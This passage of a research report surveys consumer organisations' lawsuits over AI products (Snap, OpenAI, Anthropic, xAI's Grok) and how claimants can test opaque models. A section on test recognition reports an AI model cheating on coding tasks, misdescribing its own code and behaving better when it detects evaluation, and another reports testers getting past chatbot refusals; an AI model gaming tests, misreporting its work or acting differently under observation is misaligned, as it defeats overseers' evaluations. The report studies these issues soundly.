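2. obtain consent to the use of personal data for advertising through pre-ticked boxes
3. preselect alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts, while telling them that they can switch the settings off to see fewer such advertisements

Snap may still use My AI chats for advertising if it finds a valid legal basis, such as users' explicit consent.

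Snap argued that vzbv had sued the wrong company, because only Snap's American parent collected the data. It also argued that it had a legitimate interest in using the data and that it processed no sensitive data. None of these defences succeeded. Föhlisch reports in *LG Köln* that the court required explicit consent for sensitive data even when users volunteer it. That matters for any chatbot, because people disclose their health, religion and sexuality to chatbots without much prompting.

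Germany's federal data protection commissioner submitted a written statement to the court in September 2025, and the commissioner for North Rhine-Westphalia submitted one in January 2026. Rijo reports that the judges adopted reasoning from both. Four days before the ruling, Snap sent a further submission citing guidance from European data protection authorities. The judges disregarded the new facts in it because it came too late.

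For each violation, Snap faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros, or its board members face up to six months' detention. Snap also has to pay the costs of the case and 242.99 euros for the warning letter. The court set the value in dispute at only 22,500 euros, which kept the legal fees low. *Landgericht Köln* (Hesse, 2026) notes that the judgment was not yet final on 16 October 2026, and vzbv's published documents do not mention an appeal. In the meantime, vzbv can enforce the prohibitions if it provides security of 20,000 euros.

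Hesse also describes a test in which My AI recommended alcoholic cocktails to a supposed 14-year-old girl and encouraged her to try them. The court's order prohibits Snap from preselecting alcohol as an advertising topic for a 14-year-old, but it does not cover the chatbot's recommendations. vzbv based its claim about the preselected topics on German rules against advertising alcohol and gambling to minors, and a chatbot's suggestion is probably not advertising if nobody paid for it.

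In the same pop-up that mentioned advertising, Snap told users that it had programmed My AI to avoid false, harmful or misleading answers but could not always prevent them, and that users should not rely on the chatbot's advice. vzbv challenged the sentence about data but not the one about answers. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026), vzbv believes that My AI deliberately encourages users to share personal data. That is a complaint about the chatbot's behaviour, but vzbv did not ask the court to forbid the encouragement.

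### Other actions over data

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train AI on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram from 27 May. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that later won the Aesthetify case, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction to stop the training, and the court refused on 23 May.

The court held that Meta had a legitimate interest in the data and no equally effective way to train its models without it. Meta had taken steps to limit the effect on users, who could object or make their posts private. The court also found no breach of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services. Its assessment matched that of the Irish authority that supervises Meta.

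Two differences help explain why Meta won and Snap lost. Meta wanted posts that users had already published, whereas people who write to My AI expect a private conversation. Meta also wanted the posts to train a model, while Snap was using the chats to choose advertisements for the people who had written them. The Meta ruling came from interim proceedings, so a court that examined the evidence in full could still decide differently. But by then Meta would already have trained its model on the posts, and their influence would be difficult to remove.

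Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations that includes Italy's Altroconsumo, got a faster result by complaining to a regulator. In January 2025 it asked the Italian data protection authority to examine DeepSeek, a newly popular Chinese chatbot. The authority questioned the companies behind it and within days ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The order was based on concerns about what data DeepSeek collected and where it stored them, not on the accuracy of its answers.

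vzbv has also sued Meta and Ray-Ban over their smart glasses, which have a camera and give the wearer access to Meta's AI assistant. vzbv's *Smart Glasses*, a press release of 24 November 2026, alleges that the companies break data protection rules and fail to give consumers required information. The case may affect what the companies tell buyers and what they do with recordings, but it is not directed at the assistant's answers.

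### Actions over subscriptions

On 23 November 2026, Verbraucherzentrale Brandenburg sued OpenAI's Irish company in the Brandenburg Higher Regional Court. Hesse (2026), in *Verbraucherzentrale verklagt OpenAI wegen ChatGPT-Abos*, describes two complaints:

- *Cancellation.* German law requires companies that sell subscriptions online to provide a cancellation button. The association argues that OpenAI's procedure for cancelling ChatGPT is more complicated than the law allows.
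- *Price changes.* OpenAI's terms let it change prices "as needed". The association considers the clause invalid because it gives no specific conditions and does not tie increases to higher costs.

The association had sent a warning letter in July and extended the deadline, but OpenAI did not sign a binding promise to stop. The claim also covers existing subscriptions, so a win could prevent OpenAI from using the clause against current customers. The association has good prospects on the price clause, since German courts have already rejected the clause that Amazon used to raise the price of Prime.

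Three days later, Verbraucherzentrale Niedersachsen announced warning letters to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic advertised its Claude Pro subscription in Germany at 18 euros a month before tax, and the association wants the company to show the full price (Cornelißen, 2026, *Abmahnungen für Anthropic und OpenAI*). It also objects to a statement on the price page that Anthropic may change prices and plans at its discretion. In its consumer terms, which are more precise, Anthropic promises 30 days' notice and no increase during a current subscription period. The terms also treat customers who do not cancel in time as having agreed, and no court has decided whether failing to cancel is enough to count as agreement.

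The letter to OpenAI concerns a plan to measure ChatGPT Plus usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, rather than in messages. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would share one allowance. The association calls the effect on customers "completely unclear" and fears that people who use the service as before will have to buy extra credits more often. It argues that a company may change a digital product only for a good reason, must explain the consequences clearly and may not charge more for the change.

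This complaint concerns the model more directly than the other subscription complaints do, because the allowance determines how much work a customer can get from the model. But the association could win without anyone examining the model's answers. Neither company had commented by the end of November, and a warning letter has no legal force until a company signs the promise or a court rules.

### False statements by chatbots

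The clearest action by a consumer organisation over AI outputs is Verbraucherzentrale NRW's case against Aesthetify, whose chatbot attributed false specialist titles to two doctors. According to the law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's replies as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, sees the ruling as one of two early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements much like static content, such as text on a web page.

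However, the ruling binds only the company that deployed the chatbot and does not require the developer of the underlying model to make it more truthful. The ruling was also not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Claims against developers over false statements have come mainly from the people or organisations the statements were about. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. In 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above its search results, that had falsely linked two publishers to scams. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported the ruling in June, and *Google pushes back against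 major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google disputes it.

These claimants had an advantage that a consumer organisation lacks. People and businesses have long been able to sue over false statements that damage their reputation, even if no customer relied on the statements. A reader who believed Google's summary and avoided an honest publisher would have had a much weaker claim.

A German doctors' association lost the case that comes closest to a challenge over a false medical answer. It objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery and argued that Google was abusing its market power by diverting patients with incorrect information. The Frankfurt Regional Court refused an interim injunction in September 2025. It accepted that false information in an AI Overview could break competition law, but found that this overview, read as a whole, was not wrong. The association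 had sued to protect doctors' access to patients, so the court did not consider whether the answer broke any duty to patients.

The privacy group noyb has instead used the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and is therefore one of the few laws that directly require some of a chatbot's statements to be true. In 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority because ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The group asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false statement and adjust the model.

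noyb has the status of a qualified entity, although its purpose is data protection and not consumer protection in general. A consumer organisation could bring similar complaints for people about whom a chatbot invents facts. The accuracy rule would not help with a false answer about an eye disease, because such an answer contains no personal data.

### The Dutch case over images made by Grok

In late December 2025, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, announced a feature that let users of the social network X edit pictures with Grok. People used it to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying users in January 2026 and announced further technical safeguards.

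The Dutch foundation Offlimits, which fights online sexual abuse, did not think the safeguards worked. On 4 February it demanded that the companies stop, and on 19 February it applied to a court with the support of a fund for crime victims. The Amsterdam District Court issued its *Interim Judgement* (2026) on 26 March, five weeks after the application, whereas vzbv had waited about 30 months for its judgment against Snap.

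Interim proceedings are faster because the judge decides what is plausible without settling every fact. The judge in the Offlimits case also applied a lighter version of the Dutch standing rules, because Offlimits was acting in the public interest and was not seeking damages. It did not have to name its supporters or prove how many it had. That question has delayed The Privacy Collective's case against Oracle and Salesforce for six years.

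In a letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed such images. Three days later Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing. Grok produced it without checking whether he had consented. Offlimits also obtained a sexualised image of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14. The judge found that this image raised further doubt about the safeguards, but did not decide whether it was illegal.

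The companies repeated Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok refused them, but the judge was not persuaded. The companies had also argued that no safeguard could guarantee full compliance, which contradicted their claim that Grok could not produce the images. They had not tested prompts about minors, because such tests are illegal. Nobody had explained why the new measures covered Grok on X and on its website but apparently not in its separate app.

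The case depended on what Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* calls a "narrow but decisive question", whether the companies had made the images impossible to generate or reasonable doubt remained. The companies' absolute denial made Offlimits' task much easier, because one video was enough to contradict it. If they had admitted a small failure rate, Offlimits would have had to argue about how much failure the law tolerates.

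The judge relied on two legal grounds. Undressing a real person in a picture breaks the GDPR because it uses that person's data without consent. Helping people generate child sexual abuse material violates an unwritten duty of care in Dutch civil law, even if the child is fictional.

The companies argued that users create the images and Grok is only a tool they use. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for those users have made.

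The order has four main parts:

- xAI may not generate or distribute sexual images of people living in the Netherlands through a function that undresses them without their express consent.
- xAI may not produce, distribute or offer material in the Netherlands that Dutch law classes as child pornography.
- xAI must confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied, and explain how.
- X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks the first prohibition. X's Irish company, which runs the platform in Europe, must also remove Grok if it breaks the second.

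Each of the three companies has to pay 100,000 euros for every day it disobeys, up to 10 million euros. The judge also ordered them to pay Offlimits 2,226.57 euros in legal costs.

This order is directed at the developer and limits what its model may produce. It protects only people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) believes that it applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. That fairly describes the practical effect, although xAI could try to comply by identifying Dutch residents. The judge also declined to rule on images of fictional children distributed outside the Netherlands. No appeal appears to have been reported, and it is unclear whether xAI has paid any penalty.

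Offlimits is not a consumer organisation, and a consumer organisation would not have been an obvious claimant. Most of the victims were people whose photographs someone else had uploaded to Grok. Because they were not using Grok themselves, consumer law gave them little protection.

### Other actions over Grok

In January 2026 the Brazilian consumer institute Idec asked the government to suspend Grok because of the sexualised images. Later that month the country's data protection authority, federal prosecutors and national consumer secretariat jointly recommended that X stop Grok from generating them. Idec was one of several complainants, so it does not deserve sole credit for the response. But its request shows that a consumer organisation can treat harmful images as part of its work even when many victims are not customers.

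The British Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok after it produced sexualised images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). She is suing as a victim, so she does not need special standing. If she wins, the safeguards could also protect other people, as a representative action is meant to do.

### The actions by target

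The table leaves out lawsuits in the United States, such as the one four non-profits brought in San Francisco over five developers' most advanced models. It treats the two letters from Verbraucherzentrale Niedersachsen as one action.

| Action | Consumer organisation? | Target | Result | Did an order reach the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vzbv v. Snap | Yes | Data, interface | Won; not final in October 2026 | No |
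| Verbraucherzentrale NRW v. Meta (AI training) | Yes | Data | Interim injunction refused | No |
| Euroconsumers' complaint about DeepSeek | Yes | Data | Regulator restricted data processing | No |
| vzbv v. Meta and Ray-Ban | Yes | Data, information for buyers | Pending | No |
| Verbraucherzentrale Brandenburg v. OpenAI | Yes | Terms, interface | Pending | No |
| Verbraucherzentrale Niedersachsen's letters to Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | Prices, terms | No known reply | No |
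| Verbraucherzentrale NRW v. Aesthetify | Yes | Outputs | Won; appeal allowed | Yes, but only for the deployer |
| Idec's complaint about Grok | Yes | Outputs | Authorities recommended changes | No court order |
| Offlimits v. xAI and X | No, an anti-abuse foundation | Outputs | Won in interim proceedings | Yes |
| Campact v. xAI | No, a campaign group defending its reputation | Outputs | Interim injunction | Yes, for one false claim |
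| Two publishers v. Google | No | Outputs | Google held liable; Google disputes the ruling | Yes, for false claims about the publishers |
| Doctors' association v. Google | No, a professional body | Outputs | Interim injunction refused | No |
| noyb's complaints about ChatGPT | No, a privacy group | Outputs | No known decision | No |
| Asato v. xAI | No, an individual | Outputs | Pending | Not yet |

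Consumer organisations brought eight of these 14 actions. Six of the eight concern terms, prices, data or the interface, and two concern outputs. No consumer organisation in the table has won a court order against an AI developer over its model's outputs.

The eight actions are not a complete record, and there appears to be no international register of such cases. Six are German, partly because German associations sue often and publish what they do. Organisations in countries such as India or South Korea may have brought actions that received little attention abroad. The pattern is therefore well supported for Germany but only tentative elsewhere. The six actions by other claimants cannot be used to test it, since they were selected for the table because they are about outputs.

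### Why consumer organisations choose other targets

Proof is easier in cases about a company's terms or what it shows on screen than in cases about a model's outputs. vzbv needed only three screenshots to define everything it wanted the court to forbid, and any visitor could check Anthropic's price page. But some claims about outputs have needed little more evidence. Verbraucherzentrale NRW won with three answers from one day, and Offlimits won with a handful of images.

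In both cases a single bad output was enough, because the law forbids a company from claiming a false medical title, or anyone from undressing a stranger in a picture, even once. Proof is much harder when the law tolerates some errors, as it probably does with medical answers. That difficulty can explain why no organisation has sued over a chatbot's general unreliability, but not why so few have sued over plainly unlawful statements.

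Clearer law explains more of the pattern. German law expressly requires a cancellation button, and courts have ruled on price clauses for decades. An association bringing such a case knows which rule applies and roughly how a judge will read it. The successful claims about outputs also relied on familiar rules. False professional titles, false accusations and sexual images made without consent would be unlawful if a person had produced them. The main dispute was whether the company was responsible for its AI system, and judges have mostly ruled that it was.

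By contrast, no established rule forbids a chatbot from giving an ordinary wrong answer about health or pleading with a user to keep chatting. An organisation that sued over either would have to persuade a court to extend the law, and might have to go through several appeals, as vzbv did against Facebook. Some of the more suitable rules, such as those on AI disclosure and defective software, are too new to have led to many cases.

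Lack of money explains less when a case seeks only an injunction. The value in dispute in the Snap case was less than a tenth of the German maximum, and Offlimits was awarded just over 2,000 euros in costs. The claimants spent more than these figures suggest, because an award rarely covers a lawyer's full bill and Offlimits had outside support. Still, an association that can afford to sue OpenAI over a price clause can probably afford to sue over a few false answers. Money matters more when a claim needs expert witnesses or thousands of tests.

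A lack of testing skill does not seem to be the main obstacle either. In 2025 Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and other consumer subjects to six AI tools and published a score for each. Offlimits used prompts that any user could have typed. Few consumer organisations have turned such tests into legal claims, which requires lawyers and testers to agree in advance on what would count as a breach.

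Publicity can also make a lawsuit unnecessary. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had told testers how to light matches and discussed sexual topics. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its maker, FoloToy, stopped selling it within days, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. FoloToy soon put the bear back on sale and said it had strengthened the safeguards, but no court order prevents the problem from returning.

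Consumer complaints probably also influence which targets organisations choose. Consumer advice centres hear from people who cannot cancel a subscription or who find an unexpected charge. They hear less often from people who received a false answer, because many never learn that it was false. An organisation that picks cases from the complaints it receives will therefore keep suing over bills and contracts, even if wrong answers do more harm. It took a tester, for example, to discover that Snap's chatbot recommended cocktails to a supposed 14-year-old.

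## How can a claimant prove how an opaque model behaves?

Not even the company that trained a model can reliably predict its answers by reading the billions of numbers inside it. A consumer organisation that sues over outputs therefore has to question the model, record the answers and persuade a judge that other users get similar ones. Sometimes it can also make the company hand over its own test results.

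### Three things to prove

- *The behaviour occurs.* The product gives the kind of answer the organisation objects to and, for some claims, gives it often enough to matter.
- *The company is responsible for it.* An answer can depend on the developer, the deployer, the websites the chatbot searched and the user's own words.
- *It caused harm.* Only a claimant who wants compensation normally has to show this.

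The legal duty determines how much evidence of the behaviour a court needs. A few saved answers were enough to show that Aesthetify had claimed false medical titles. But if the law only requires reasonable care, one wrong answer proves little, since a careful company's chatbot also makes mistakes. The consumer organisation then needs an error rate and something to compare it with, such as the company's advertising or a rival product.

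Comparisons also help to show who is responsible. Suppose a health app that runs on another company's model tells users to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The organisation can ask the model developer's own chatbot the same questions. If that chatbot refuses to give such advice, the likely cause is the app's instructions or missing filters, although the app may use an older version of the model.

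A company may also blame errors on the websites its chatbot uses. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. Errors in the more than 3,000 guides often came from unreliable websites that the chatbots cited. A claimant can answer that the company chose to let its chatbot use such sources. The claimant should still save the cited pages, because they show whether the error came from the source or the chatbot.

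### How to test a model from outside

A test that will survive cross-examination needs more discipline than one for a newspaper article:

1. Write down the questions, and what counts as a breach, before the first run. Otherwise the company can argue that the testers searched for failures and kept the worst ones.
2. Use the product that consumers use, with its default settings and a new account. Record the date, country, subscription and model version, and save the whole conversation.
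3. Write as real users do, with vague questions and missing details, so that the company cannot easily say that the testers provoked the answers.
4. Ask each question many times, starting a new chat each time.
5. Have independent experts grade the answers without knowing which product wrote them. Two experts should grade each answer separately and report how often they agree.

Language models can do some of this work. They can play the user, as one did in the study of companion apps, and grade thousands of answers, but people need to check a sample carefully. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on programming tasks. A closer reading showed that the automatic graders were right to flag work that had at first seemed honest, and that Fable had misdescribed its own code.

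### How many runs are enough?

If a chatbot gets eight of 40 questions wrong, its measured error rate is 20%, but another 40 questions of the same kind might produce five errors or 11. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of such tests. For eight errors in 40 questions, the range is about 9% to 36%. The company could therefore argue that its chatbot may be wrong only once in 11 answers, and the consumer organisation that it may be wrong more than once in three. With 80 errors in 400 questions, the range narrows to about 16% to 24%.

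Detecting rare faults takes many more runs. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, each run has a 99% chance of not showing it. The chance that it appears in none of 300 independent runs is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so a tester has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who stops after 40 runs has about a one-in-three chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the fault rate, or 30 runs for a 10% fault and 3,000 for a 0.1% fault.

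If 300 runs show no fault, the true fault rate is probably below about 1%, but it may not be zero. At a 1% rate, a product with a million relevant conversations a month would still fail in 10,000 of them.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the questions represent the use in dispute. Asking 40 questions ten times each produces 400 answers but less information than asking 400 different questions, because a model that gets a rule wrong may do so in all ten answers to the same question. A set of deliberately difficult questions cannot show how often the chatbot fails in everyday use.

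The 95% level is a scientific convention, not a legal rule. An English civil court only has to find that a fact is more likely than not, while a German judge normally has to be convinced of it. A range too wide for a scientific journal may therefore still help a claimant, particularly in England.

### Which?'s test of six AI tools

In September 2025, Which? put its 40 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Testers worked from a UK internet address and used a virtual machine, a simulated computer they could reset to the same state before each run. According to Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, they kept the text and a video of every search. An AI Overview appeared for only 28 questions, so the test produced 228 answers.

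Which?'s experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility (including whether it gave suitable warnings), then combined the marks into a score out of 100. Perplexity scored highest with 71, ChatGPT scored 64, and Meta AI scored lowest with 55.

A lawyer could not present these scores as error rates. Meta AI's score of 55 does not mean that 45% of its answers were wrong, because an accurate answer could lose marks for being unclear. Each tool answered each question only once, so the test cannot show whether an error was persistent or a one-off. The markers included staff from Which?'s own helplines, and a company would question their independence if Which? were the claimant.

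Some of the individual answers would be better evidence. Testers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the yearly limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, which would help a claimant argue that a careful company could have prevented the bad advice. The question contained a trap, but a saver who doesn't know the limit might well ask it.

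OpenAI replied that people researching products should select ChatGPT's search tool, and that its newest default model, GPT-5, was its most accurate yet. In court, these points would become objections that Which? had used the wrong settings and an old model. The first objection is weak if most customers never change the settings. Which? could answer the second only by running the test again.

### The test of voting questions

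Innovating for the Public Good, an American non-profit, commissioned a test of seven AI products before the November 2026 midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers the products gave in October about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

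Voting is not a consumer transaction, so the UCPD would not cover these answers. But a consumer organisation could make the same distinction between errors in general and errors that could mislead someone into a costly decision. A court is more likely to care about the second, smaller group.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface (API), where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. The objection was reasonable, since Cantor and colleagues found large differences between API and web answers to questions about suicide. A claimant can avoid this dispute by testing the consumer product and using the API only for additional runs.

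Consumer products can also contain information that the bare model lacks. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that official voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works was available directly in ChatGPT. A test through the API could miss this feature, and a test run in early October might not reflect what voters saw in November.

McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that the broadcaster NPR ran a separate test and found chatbots recommending candidates. All five chatbots refused at first. The testers got around most refusals by saying that the user was in a hurry, and four of the five chatbots produced lists of candidates. OpenAI said the experiment was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". This objection is strong against a claim about typical behaviour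 but weak against a claim that a safeguard doesn't work, because real users are often in a hurry.

Different tests of election answers have produced very different figures:

| Test | What the testers asked | One of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Seven products, questions about how to vote | 13.9% of answers wrong or outdated |
| Forum AI | Four chatbots, more than 3,100 questions about news topics | Nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error |
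| The Washington Post | Six chatbots, more than 3,000 voter guides | 48% failure to name the address's congressional district |

The Forum AI figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The results do not necessarily conflict, because a long voter guide has more chances for error than an answer about one deadline. But a company would cite whichever figure suits it, so the claimant has to explain why its questions match the alleged breach.

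ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) is a better example for claimants to follow in two respects. The research group collected 400 answers from each of six models, enough to measure each model's error rate to within about five percentage points if the answers are independent. It also published the prompt it used to classify the answers, so a company's expert can check the grading.

### What happens when the company updates the model

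States United's *AI and Elections* shows how an update can disrupt a test. The group was studying how Google AI and ChatGPT answered voters' questions when, around 2 February 2026, Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links. The change was uneven and seemed to affect election questions more than others. A single error rate for the whole period would not have accurately described Google AI's answers either before or after the change.

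A claimant should repeat a fixed set of questions, perhaps monthly, date every answer and report the results for each model version separately. If a fault persists through three updates, the company will find it hard to dismiss as a temporary defect. Even if the fault disappears, the dated answers can support an injunction over the old practice.

The organisation should finish its first round of tests before it sends a warning letter, which may prompt the company to change or withdraw the product, as Aesthetify did. In Germany, a claimant can also ask a court to appoint an expert to secure evidence before a lawsuit begins. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can punish it for deleting records. A claimant should ask for the old model, its standing instructions and its filters, since the model alone may not reproduce what consumers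 saw.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and reduce emissions during them. AI models can behave differently under test without being programmed to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

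Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, though it does not always do so. In one of peralice's programming tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the older Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative.

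Such results mostly weaken evidence that a product is safe. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, it may have faults in ordinary use that neither the company's tests nor a consumer organisation's tests reveal. A fault that does appear in a test may be more common in ordinary use.

A company could instead argue that its model recognised a fictional situation and played along. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thought the situation was simulated. They were investigating a security incident, and a court need not follow them. But their advice suits consumer cases well, because a chatbot that mistakes a real teenager for a tester and encourages self-harm is still dangerous.

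The problem is probably smaller for ordinary consumer questions. A request for advice about itchy eyes looks the same whether a patient or a tester types it, whereas an elaborate story about a crisis may look artificial. Organisations can also collect real conversations from users who agree to share them. These users are not a representative sample, but their chats can confirm that a fault found in testing also affects customers.

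### What developers and outside trackers publish

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities and safety test results. It can be valuable evidence because a company cannot easily dispute its own figures. If a company reported in a system card that a safeguard often fails in long conversations, the card would also show that the company knew of the weakness when it advertised the product.

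But the developer decides what to test and how to present the results. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported signs that recognising a test had shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. A judge reading the card could not tell whether the other safety results were too favourable, or by how much.

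If claimants use system cards as evidence against the companies that publish them, companies could also start writing vaguer ones. Courts can limit this by treating a missing test as seriously as a bad result. A company that never measured how its companion app responds to suicidal users should not fare better in court than one that did and disclosed the failures.

Outside trackers run the same tests on several companies' models, so no developer controls the comparison. In an unfinished benchmark by peralice's group, Goodhart Labs, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average and Opus 5.5, the model with the next lowest rate, in about 30%. But cheating on a programming task is not a breach of consumer law. Trackers are more useful to a consumer organisation when they measure something consumers rely on, as the continuing study of voting answers does. They can also show that a competitor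 has already solved a problem the defendant calls unavoidable.

### Making the company disclose evidence

Outside tests cannot reveal what a company knew, why it removed a filter or how often real users complained. The European Union recognised this problem in the RAD's preamble, which notes that the trader may hold the necessary evidence exclusively. Under Article 18, a court must be able to order disclosure if the organisation:

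- provides the reasonably available evidence, which must be sufficient to support the action
- indicates that the defendant or a third party controls further evidence
- asks for that evidence

An organisation therefore needs some test results of its own before it can ask for the company's. It should request specific documents, such as safety test results from the month before release, because the court has to consider whether the request is proportionate. The court can also order third parties to disclose evidence, so an organisation suing the deployer of a companion app could ask for records from the developer of the underlying model.

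The defendant can also request disclosure of the organisation's records, including the test runs in which the chatbot answered perfectly. Disclosure would embarrass an organisation that had published 12 alarming answers but left out 2,000 harmless ones. National rules determine the details, but every member state must have effective penalties for refusing to comply.

Article 12 of the UCPD goes further by letting a court require a company to prove its factual claims, if this seems appropriate in view of the interests of everyone involved. If the evidence is missing or inadequate, the court can treat the claim as false. This helps claimants challenge advertisements such as "our chatbot never gives medical advice", and may help when a shop's chatbot makes statements about the shop's own products. The rule does not require a developer to prove every fact that a general chatbot mentions.

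American courts give claimants the most extensive access to evidence. In discovery, the stage before trial when the parties exchange information, a claimant can demand documents and question employees under oath. Requests must be relevant and proportionate, and usually have to wait until the claim has survived an early attempt to dismiss it. In California and the District of Columbia, a company that asks for dismissal on free-speech grounds can normally pause discovery.

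In a copyright case, a claimant can obtain a large sample of a model's conversations. In November 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. In a sample of that size, an expert could find a fault that occurs once in a million conversations. Because the conversations come from ordinary use, the expert would not need to worry that the model had behaved differently under test.

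European organisations can sometimes use American discovery too. A federal law lets a party to a foreign lawsuit ask a US court to order a company in its district to produce evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that judges may grant such requests but do not have to.

Companies will often object that training data, system instructions or safety tests are trade secrets. Courts can respond by letting only lawyers and independent experts see the documents. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling concerns a person's right to an explanation under the GDPR, but it makes a flat refusal to disclose harder to defend. Under confidential access, however, a consumer organisation may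 see alarming test results and be unable to warn the public about them.

### When a court can presume a defect

In compensation cases, the new Product Liability Directive lets claimants seek disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume certain facts without full proof unless the company disproves them. Under Article 9, an injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask for relevant evidence. The court can require the company to present it in an accessible and understandable form, which matters when the evidence is millions of log entries.

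Article 10 contains presumptions about the defect and its link to the damage:

- The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- It presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
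- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. The claimant must still show that the presumed fact is likely.

A user with a known history of self-harm might be injured after a companion app ignores several explicit messages about suicide. If the company withholds its records of how the safeguard worked, the court would presume a defect. If it discloses them but no expert can explain the failure, the claimant could rely on the rule about complexity. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that the safeguard worked and displayed a message with a crisis line, which the user closed.

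These rules do not settle whether a chatbot's advice counts as part of the product. Because the 1985 directive still covers older products, a court may also have to decide when an updated chatbot becomes a new product.

### What the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive cost

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who claim damages because someone was at fault, for example through negligence. A court could have ordered a company to disclose information about a high-risk AI system and, if the company refused, would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. A court could also have presumed that a proven fault led to the AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one.

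The second presumption was meant to help claimants who could show that a developer skipped a safety test and that a chatbot then gave dangerous advice, but not that the missing test led to the advice. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the damage. For systems that are not high-risk, which include most general chatbots, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link between the fault and the output excessively difficult to prove.

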